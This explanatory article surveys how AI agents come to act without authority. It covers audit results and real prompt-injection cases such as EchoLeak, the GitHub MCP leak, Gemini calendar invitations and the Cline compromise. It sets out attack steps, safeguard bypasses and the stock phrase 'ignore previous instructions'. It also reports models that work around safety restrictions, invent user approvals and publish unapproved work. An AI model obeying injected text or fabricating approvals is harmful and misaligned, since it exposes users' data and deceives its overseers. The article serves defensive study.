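Prompt injection is only one way for an agent to act without authority. Someone may tell Ana's assistant, "I'm her husband, and she has agreed to this", or the assistant may invent an approval that appears nowhere in the transcript.

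Anthropic looks for both errors in an automated audit. "Accepting unverifiable authorization" means treating a claim of permission as verified and then doing something the model would otherwise decline. "Input hallucination" means inventing or seriously misrepresenting a file, a tool's output or something the user said earlier. In each simulated session, one model plays the users and tools, and another scores the tested model's behaviour. The September audit ran about 4,100 sessions per model, based on about 2,100 scenarios.

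Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and about as readily as Mythos 5. It took slightly more actions without the required human approval than Opus 5 did, but fewer than Mythos 5. But it invented inputs significantly less often than earlier models and was better at respecting the user's stated limits. A model can therefore become more accurate about what a user wrote and still be too willing to believe someone who claims to speak for that user.

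The audit's judge scores nearly every session on every measure, including sessions in which nobody claims any authority, and then averages the results. The averages therefore depend on how many scenarios involve such a claim, so they aren't failure rates, and Anthropic recommends using them mainly to compare models. A useful rate would be the number of false claims the model accepted divided by the number it encountered.

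Anthropic used Mythos 5, one of the models being compared, as the judge. It also acknowledges limited coverage of very long tasks, compaction and work shared between agents. Fei and colleagues, Cerruti and colleagues, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that records of authority go wrong in those conditions.

### Overstated authorization in real use

Anthropic also monitors its models' work inside the company, which comes closer to measuring behavior in deployment. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Fable 5.1 worked around safety restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In one case, it satisfied an approval check with a quotation the user had never written.

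A completion is one response from the model, and a long task can contain hundreds. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the cases were independent, about 2% of tasks with 200 completions would contain at least one case. The share of tasks with overstated authorization is probably much lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and only some of the cases involve overstated authorization.

But most completions give the model no reason to claim an approval. Suppose one in a thousand involves a check that requires the user's consent. A rate of 0.01% of all completions would then be 10% of the completions where the problem could arise. Anthropic reports neither the number of completions that involve such a check nor the total number of completions, and the monitored traffic includes test runs as well as ordinary work. The rate also counts only the cases an automated monitor detected. To estimate how many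 it missed, someone would have to check a random sample of unflagged transcripts by hand.

Anthropic says Fable 5.1 may be slightly more likely than its predecessor to distort the user's intentions when instructing sub-agents, although changes to the company's safeguards and instructions could explain the difference. A sub-agent told "the user wants this posted" can check that independently only if the harness passes along the user's own message.

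### Injected text on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) provides the most detailed count of attacks that agents might meet. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts (roughly, websites), or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

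Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected machines, raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. These searches returned only matching pages, so the additional cases can't be used to estimate how common injections are. The table shows the injections' main aims. Some injections had more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

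| Apparent aim | Injections | Share of 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI produce useless output, such as random numbers | 8,469 | 55% |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Run a damaging command | 157 | 1% |
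| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 0.1% |

The share of injections aimed at real harm depends on what counts as harm. Khodayari and colleagues class everything meant to disrupt or manipulate an AI as offensive, which could cover up to two-thirds of the injections. Theft and damaging commands make up only about 1%. Much of the rest looks like website owners trying to keep scrapers away. Site operators had placed 81% of the injections in the crawl, and comments and other user posts accounted for 2%.

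If the same mix applies across the crawl, roughly one page in ten million contains an attempt at theft or damage. An agent may be less exposed, because about half of the injections were in HTTP headers (technical information sent with a page), which many browsing tools never show the model. It may also be far more exposed if its work takes it to pages that an attacker has chosen, since an average over the whole web is a poor guide to the risk for someone a thief has targeted.

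The researchers also tested the injections in 5,200 trials with 13 models asked to summarize a page. Models obeyed at most 8% of the time, with the highest rates among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. A harness that converts a page to plain text discards the evidence that a sentence came from a hidden element or a comment.

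Google ran a similar search on monthly crawls of 2 to 3 billion pages each and described the results in April 2026. It looked for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the matches and had people review the results. Most were pranks, attempts to improve a site's ranking, guidance for AI summaries or efforts to deter AI visitors. A small number were meant to steal data and several to delete files, but the methods were crude. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be a dozen pages or thousands.

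Both searches would miss an attack phrased in unfamiliar words, and the crawls exclude most social media. Khodayari and colleagues checked that their matches were real injections, but nobody knows how many others their list of phrases missed.

### Email and criminal tools

Neither search covers email, which is how the notice reached Ana's assistant. Mailboxes are private, so a comparable count would have to come from a provider. Google runs one of the largest mail services, and its *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection as a continuing threat that can't be solved once and left behind.

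Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals are developing injection tools to target AI agents. The report is evidence of intent and fits Google's expectation that attacks will grow in number and sophistication. It doesn't establish how many people use the tools or how often they succeed.

Even a mail provider that scanned every message for injected instructions would probably not count Ana's notice, because it contains no command.

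## Case reports of instructions taken from the wrong party

Researchers, vendors and users have described individual agent failures in detail. Unlike system cards, these reports can't give a failure rate, but they show how an agent in a real product came to act on text from a party with no right to order the action. For each case, the questions are who wrote the text, how it reached the agent, whose authority the agent used, what the agent did, and which label, check or record would have stopped or explained it.

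Of the six cases here, only the compromise of the coding tool Cline was an attack that reached users. In three others, researchers demonstrated working attacks that had no known victims. The last two involved no outside attacker. In one, the coding agent Claude Code wrote approvals and attributed them to the user. In the other, a cloud provider sent instructions to its customers' agents.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

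Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Labs found that an outsider could make Copilot leak internal data by sending an employee a single email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack works:

1. The attacker sends a long email that repeats the same instructions under many headings, such as employee onboarding and leave of absence. Copilot's search is then likely to retrieve it for many different questions.
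2. The employee asks Copilot a question, and the search puts the email into the transcript beside internal documents.
3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot picks out the most sensitive information it can see and writes it into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker's server without a click.

Microsoft had three safeguards against this, and Aim Labs got past all of them. A classifier for injected instructions missed the email because it never mentioned an AI and read like a request to its human recipient. A filter removed links to outside sites but missed those written in a less common way. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request.

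Ravia compares the email to a program without privileges that gets a privileged program to open files for it. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, since Copilot used the employee's right to read company documents for someone who didn't have that right. The harmful step was writing an answer, so a harness that checked only tool calls would have missed the attack.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend several remedies in *EchoLeak*. One is to mark outside text and tell the model that the marked text has no authority, which works only if the model follows that instruction. Another is access control based on provenance, which ordinary code can enforce. For example, the harness could refuse to load outside images in any answer written after Copilot had read an outside email. Under Denning's join rule, this restriction would cover a great many answers, but few of them need an image from an unknown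 site.

The email also told its recipient not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources it cited. The employee would have seen at most a broken image. If the harness had listed the retrieved documents itself, the list would have included the email, though that alone wouldn't prove the email had caused the leak.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings in June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. It worked against a real product, but it has no known victims. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

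### A GitHub issue that reached private repositories

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how someone could use such an issue to reach private data through an agent connected to GitHub's official MCP server.

The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one for a Pacman game, where they filed a malicious issue. Willison's post, also called *GitHub MCP Exploited*, quotes part of the issue, in which the researchers praised the project, regretted that its author was not widely recognized, and asked for a fix that began with reading a file in each of the author's repositories.

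The user asked Claude 4 Opus only to look at the game's open issues. Claude read the malicious issue, then the private repositories, and opened a pull request (a proposed change) on the game's public repository. Anyone could read the pull request, which contained the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

Every tool worked as designed, so Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't solve the problem by changing its server alone. The agent could access all the user's repositories, although the request concerned only one.

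Argument-level labels that track only trust might have let the pull request through, since the user had named the destination repository and such systems accept ordinary content from any source. A secrecy label would have worked better because it would have marked text from the private repository before the agent sent it to a public one. A list of permitted calls would also have helped, since a request to look at issues doesn't include permission to publish anything.

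Invariant Labs proposes a blunter rule that limits the agent to one repository per session. This blocks the attack, but also any legitimate task that involves two repositories. The company sells security software that enforces rules of this kind. Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

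GitHub (2025) later introduced a partial defence that scans agents' tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks a common way to steal credentials, but it would probably not have caught the salary, which doesn't have the recognizable format of a token.

### Calendar invitations that imitated the user

The malicious text in the GitHub case was worded as an ordinary suggestion. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) instead presented their text as the user's own orders. They attacked assistants based on Google's Gemini model through emails, shared documents and, most often, the titles of calendar invitations. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation.

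A typical title began with fake markers suggesting that the list of calendar events had ended. Next came the claim that "the user asked you" to act as the agent for home devices, followed by a fake user-prompt marker. In Edelman and colleagues' terms, the title combined false structure with false content.

The title also told Gemini to wait until the user typed a word such as "thanks". The delay got around one of Google's safeguards. Gemini's calendar agent couldn't start the home agent itself, because only the orchestrator, the model that talks to the user, could start other agents. The attack therefore took two turns:

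1. The user asks about upcoming events. The calendar agent returns the poisoned title, which becomes part of the orchestrator's transcript.
2. The user thanks Gemini. The orchestrator treats this as the awaited signal and starts the home agent.

The researchers used this method to open windows, switch on a boiler and start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. With two invitations, they got Gemini to write the names of the user's meetings into a web address and open it.

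An investigator who relied on the order of events in the log might conclude that the user told the assistant to open the window, because the user's genuine message comes immediately before the window opens and the invitation comes a turn earlier. Running the session again without the invitation would give better evidence. Nassi and colleagues suggest a similar comparison as a defence, in which the assistant would simulate the session without the outside data and ask the user for confirmation if the outcome changed.

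The researchers ran all the attacks on their own accounts and reported them in February 2025. Before the paper came out, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers for injected text. In its statement in the paper, Google describes the techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on the live product.

Nassi and colleagues rated 10 of their 14 threats as high risk or worse. The ratings depend partly on a likelihood score, which measures how easy an attack is to carry out, not how often anyone has tried it.

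### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a Claude-based agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), a security researcher's account of the resulting flaw, reproduces the agent's configuration. The harness pasted each issue's title into the same prompt as Cline's instructions, so no role tag separated a stranger's words from the developers'. Any GitHub user could start the agent by filing an issue, and the agent could run commands on Cline's build system.

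Khan worked out how an attacker could get from an issue title to a release of Cline:

1. The title states that the agent must install a helper tool before it can continue.
2. The agent installs the tool, which runs the attacker's code. The model has no chance to inspect that code first.
3. The code fills a cache, a store of reusable files, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub then deletes the older files, and the attacker puts altered ones in their place.
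4. Cline's nightly release process loads the altered files, which steal the tokens for publishing new versions.

The sorting agent had only limited permissions on GitHub, but it was dangerous because it shared a cache with a process that had much greater authority. A review of the agent's token would not have revealed this risk.

Claude Opus 4.5 installed the tool every time Khan tested it on a copy of the repository. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and sent several reminders. Cline acted only after Khan published his findings on 9 February, and then removed the agent within about half an hour.

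By then, someone else had probably used the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used an AI tool to search public archives of GitHub activity. He found that on 28 January an account called "glthub-actions", with a lowercase L in place of the first "i", had filed an issue with a title very similar to Khan's test title. The account closed the issue within about five minutes and changed its title to "user error". Khan had run his tests in a public repository, and Bargury concludes that the attacker copied the method from there.

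On 17 February, someone used a stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the company had meant to cancel the token eight days earlier but had deleted the wrong one. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

The altered version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on users' computers without their consent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, although one person or automated system can download a package several times. Cline found no other changes to the package and no theft of user data. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter proving a point, partly because the same account had targeted a test repository that another company had opened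 to bug hunters.

The attack certainly had victims, but the attacker's route in is inferred. Khan calls the sorting agent the most obvious way in but does not confirm that the attacker used it. Bargury is more confident that the attacker did, because the issue's title and timing fit and Cline's release logs contain traces of an altered cache. None of the three accounts includes a transcript of the agent's run on that issue, which would show whether it obeyed the title.

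Cline says future agents of this kind will have read-only access and no ability to run commands, which protects the build system even if the model can't tell an issue title from an instruction. Cline also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with signed records that link each release to its source code and build. These records would expose a package published from outside the build system, but not one that attackers produced by altering the build's cache, because that build would be genuine and its signature valid. Cline therefore also stopped using the cache in its release process.

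### Approvals that Claude Code wrote itself

An agent can also mistake its own text for the user's instructions, even when the user is the only other party. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking the agent to preview an article and list its five worst errors. It found five, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the uncorrected draft. When he asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

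On another occasion, the agent asked whether to continue searching for flights and then answered its own question. In the answer, it thanked itself and promised that the user, Dwyer, would check the remaining routes by hand, which Dwyer had never said.

These incidents date from January. In April, Dwyer's follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), collected similar reports from other people. In one, Claude ordered the removal of a rented processor and attributed the order to the user. In another, it asked whether to commit changes to a code repository and treated its own question as approval.

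Dwyer blamed the harness, which he thought was labelling the model's private reasoning as messages from the user. This would explain why the model was so sure of its answer, because if the approval appeared under a user tag, the model was reading the tag correctly.

Other users doubted this explanation. They had seen the same behaviour in other interfaces and with other companies' models, including on ChatGPT's website, which a bug in Claude Code's harness couldn't explain. Several examples came from conversations near the model's context limit, which fits either explanation. The harness might have put a compaction summary under a user tag, or the model might have misattributed its own words, as in the reality-monitoring experiments.

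The forum post *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* describes further cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. While monitoring training runs, Claude sometimes wrote a message that began with the word "Human" and then followed the instructions in it. The visible label suggests that the model typed the message as ordinary text, since users don't normally see real role tags. One commenter thought Anthropic had trained the model to predict users' messages as well as its own, while another suspected that the tags had broken.

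In any single case, the stored transcript could show whether the harness or the model was at fault. The model's words would appear under a user tag if the harness mislabeled them, and under the model's own tag if the model misattributed them. But the published evidence consists mainly of screenshots and copied text, which show the conversation only after the interface has formatted it.

A gate like Fei and colleagues' would work for both causes, because the invented approval would match no user message recorded by the harness. A confirmation window before publishing would also have helped Dwyer, who had been running his agents with permission checks turned off. He objects that limits on access are a separate matter, and he is right that they wouldn't correct the attribution, but they would have kept the draft off the web.

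Dwyer suffered no lasting harm. None of these posts includes an explanation from Anthropic, but the behaviour resembles the invented user quotation that the company found in its own monitoring of Fable 5.1.

### Alibaba Cloud's instructions to agents

In the last case, the source was exactly who it appeared to be. A developer had spent about an hour using an agent to query Alibaba Cloud through the company's official command-line tool. In the night before 1 December 2026, the service began to return errors written for the agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that they requested:

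- the computer's login name and the email address attached to the user's code
- its public internet address and location in the cloud
- the agent's name and model
- the address of the code repository
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and tools

Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* that the message threatened to reject the agent's request if it didn't comply and promised access to further requests if it did. The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent sent data, but Alibaba Cloud hasn't disclosed whether it received any.

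The developer's checks indicate that the messages came from Alibaba Cloud itself. The connection had a valid certificate for the company's domain, and the messages appeared only when a request carried the official tool's exact identifying text. The developer ran these tests on only one computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. But the company confirmed on 2 December that it had sent such prompts.

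Alibaba Cloud described the messages as a defence against automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests. It promised to use such measures only with conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning them as prompts. It did not explain why a single request could trigger the message. According to Cornelißen, it had not confirmed by 7 December that the change was in place. He also notes that a security researcher had published nearly identical text about 40 minutes before the developer's trouble began, after a different website sent it to his testing tool. Nobody has confirmed a connection between the two incidents.

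A provider may refuse requests to its own service or ask a customer for information, but it has no right to order the customer's agent to collect files from the customer's computer. Here it was easy to tell that the instruction came from the provider, but the provider had no authority to give it, as with a genuine notice from Ana's landlord.

Restricting the agent to approved websites wouldn't have stopped the transfer, because the destination given in the message was on Alibaba Cloud's own domain. The harness would have needed a rule that local data may leave the computer only when the user's task requires it. Labelling the response as untrusted might not have been enough either. Cornelißen mentions that in ARTEX, a security testing framework, the model carried out an injected command even though the framework explicitly marked tool output as untrusted.

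### The six cases compared

| Case | Who wrote the text | Channel | Authority at stake | What followed | What would have stopped or explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (demonstration) | Aim Labs, as an outsider | Email retrieved by Copilot | The employee's right to read company data | Copilot put internal data into an image address | A block on outside images; a list of retrieved documents made by the harness |
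| GitHub issue (demonstration) | Invariant Labs, as a stranger | Issue returned by a tool | The user's access to private repositories | The agent published private details | A secrecy label on private text; a list of permitted calls |
| Calendar invitations (demonstration) | Nassi and colleagues, as outsiders | Event title returned by the calendar agent | The user's control of home devices and apps | Gemini opened windows and started a video call | User confirmation; a rerun without the invitation |
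| Cline (attack with victims) | Probably the account "glthub-actions" | Issue title pasted into the agent's prompt | The agent's right to run commands on Cline's build system | Theft of a publishing token, then about 4,000 downloads of an altered package | No right to run commands; a separate cache for releases; the agent's transcript |
| Claude Code (no attacker) | The model | Its own output, possibly under a user tag | The user's right to approve publication | The agent published an uncorrected draft | A record of what the user sent; the stored transcript |
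| Alibaba Cloud (no outside attacker) | Alibaba Cloud | Error message from its official service | The user's right to share local data | No known disclosure | A rule that local data leaves only when the user's task requires it |

In each of these cases, the harness needed to check which instructions the sender was entitled to give. Checking the sender's identity would have done little, because the outsiders could write from their own accounts and Alibaba Cloud's certificate was valid. The calendar titles falsely claimed to relay the user's wishes, but the invitations came from the attacker's account.

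Better role tags would have helped more in some cases than in others. Cline's harness put a stranger's words into the agent's instructions, which its developers could have avoided. The GitHub issue correctly came back through a tool, but Claude followed the instructions in it anyway.

All six cases also involve an instruction or an approval, whereas Ana's notice depends solely on a false fact. The nearest case is the Cline title, which presented a malicious step as a technical requirement. False facts alone may still cause harm that isn't reported as an agent failure. If an assistant paid a thief because of a false account number, the victim and the bank might record it as ordinary invoice fraud and never examine the agent.

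### Gaps in the public record

None of these reports gives the number of attempts or users exposed, so they can't show how often such failures happen. Khan reports that Claude obeyed in every test but doesn't say how many tests he ran. Publicity also affects how many cases are reported. After Dwyer's April article reached the top of the forum Hacker News, readers sent in more examples. The problem may have been growing, or readers may only have started to recognize failures that were already happening.

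The reports also contain little evidence about what happened inside the models. Copilot might have mistaken the email for the employee's request, which would be role confusion. Or it might have correctly represented the text as an email and followed it because it sounded like company policy. Both would produce the same answer. Claude's later statement that Dwyer had written the approval doesn't show what caused that error either.

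Undisclosed cases are the hardest to assess. Researchers and security firms choose which attacks to publish, and some of them sell defences against those attacks. Vendors can fix a hosted product without telling customers much. In its one-sentence description of CVE-2026-42824, a later flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft states that an unauthorized attacker could use command injection to disclose information. The description doesn't identify the channel, the kind of text or the data at risk, so most of the table's columns would be blank.

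Bargury could reconstruct the Cline attack because public archives had kept a copy of the deleted issue. Private email has no such archive, so an outside investigator would have had much less evidence if the instruction had arrived by email.
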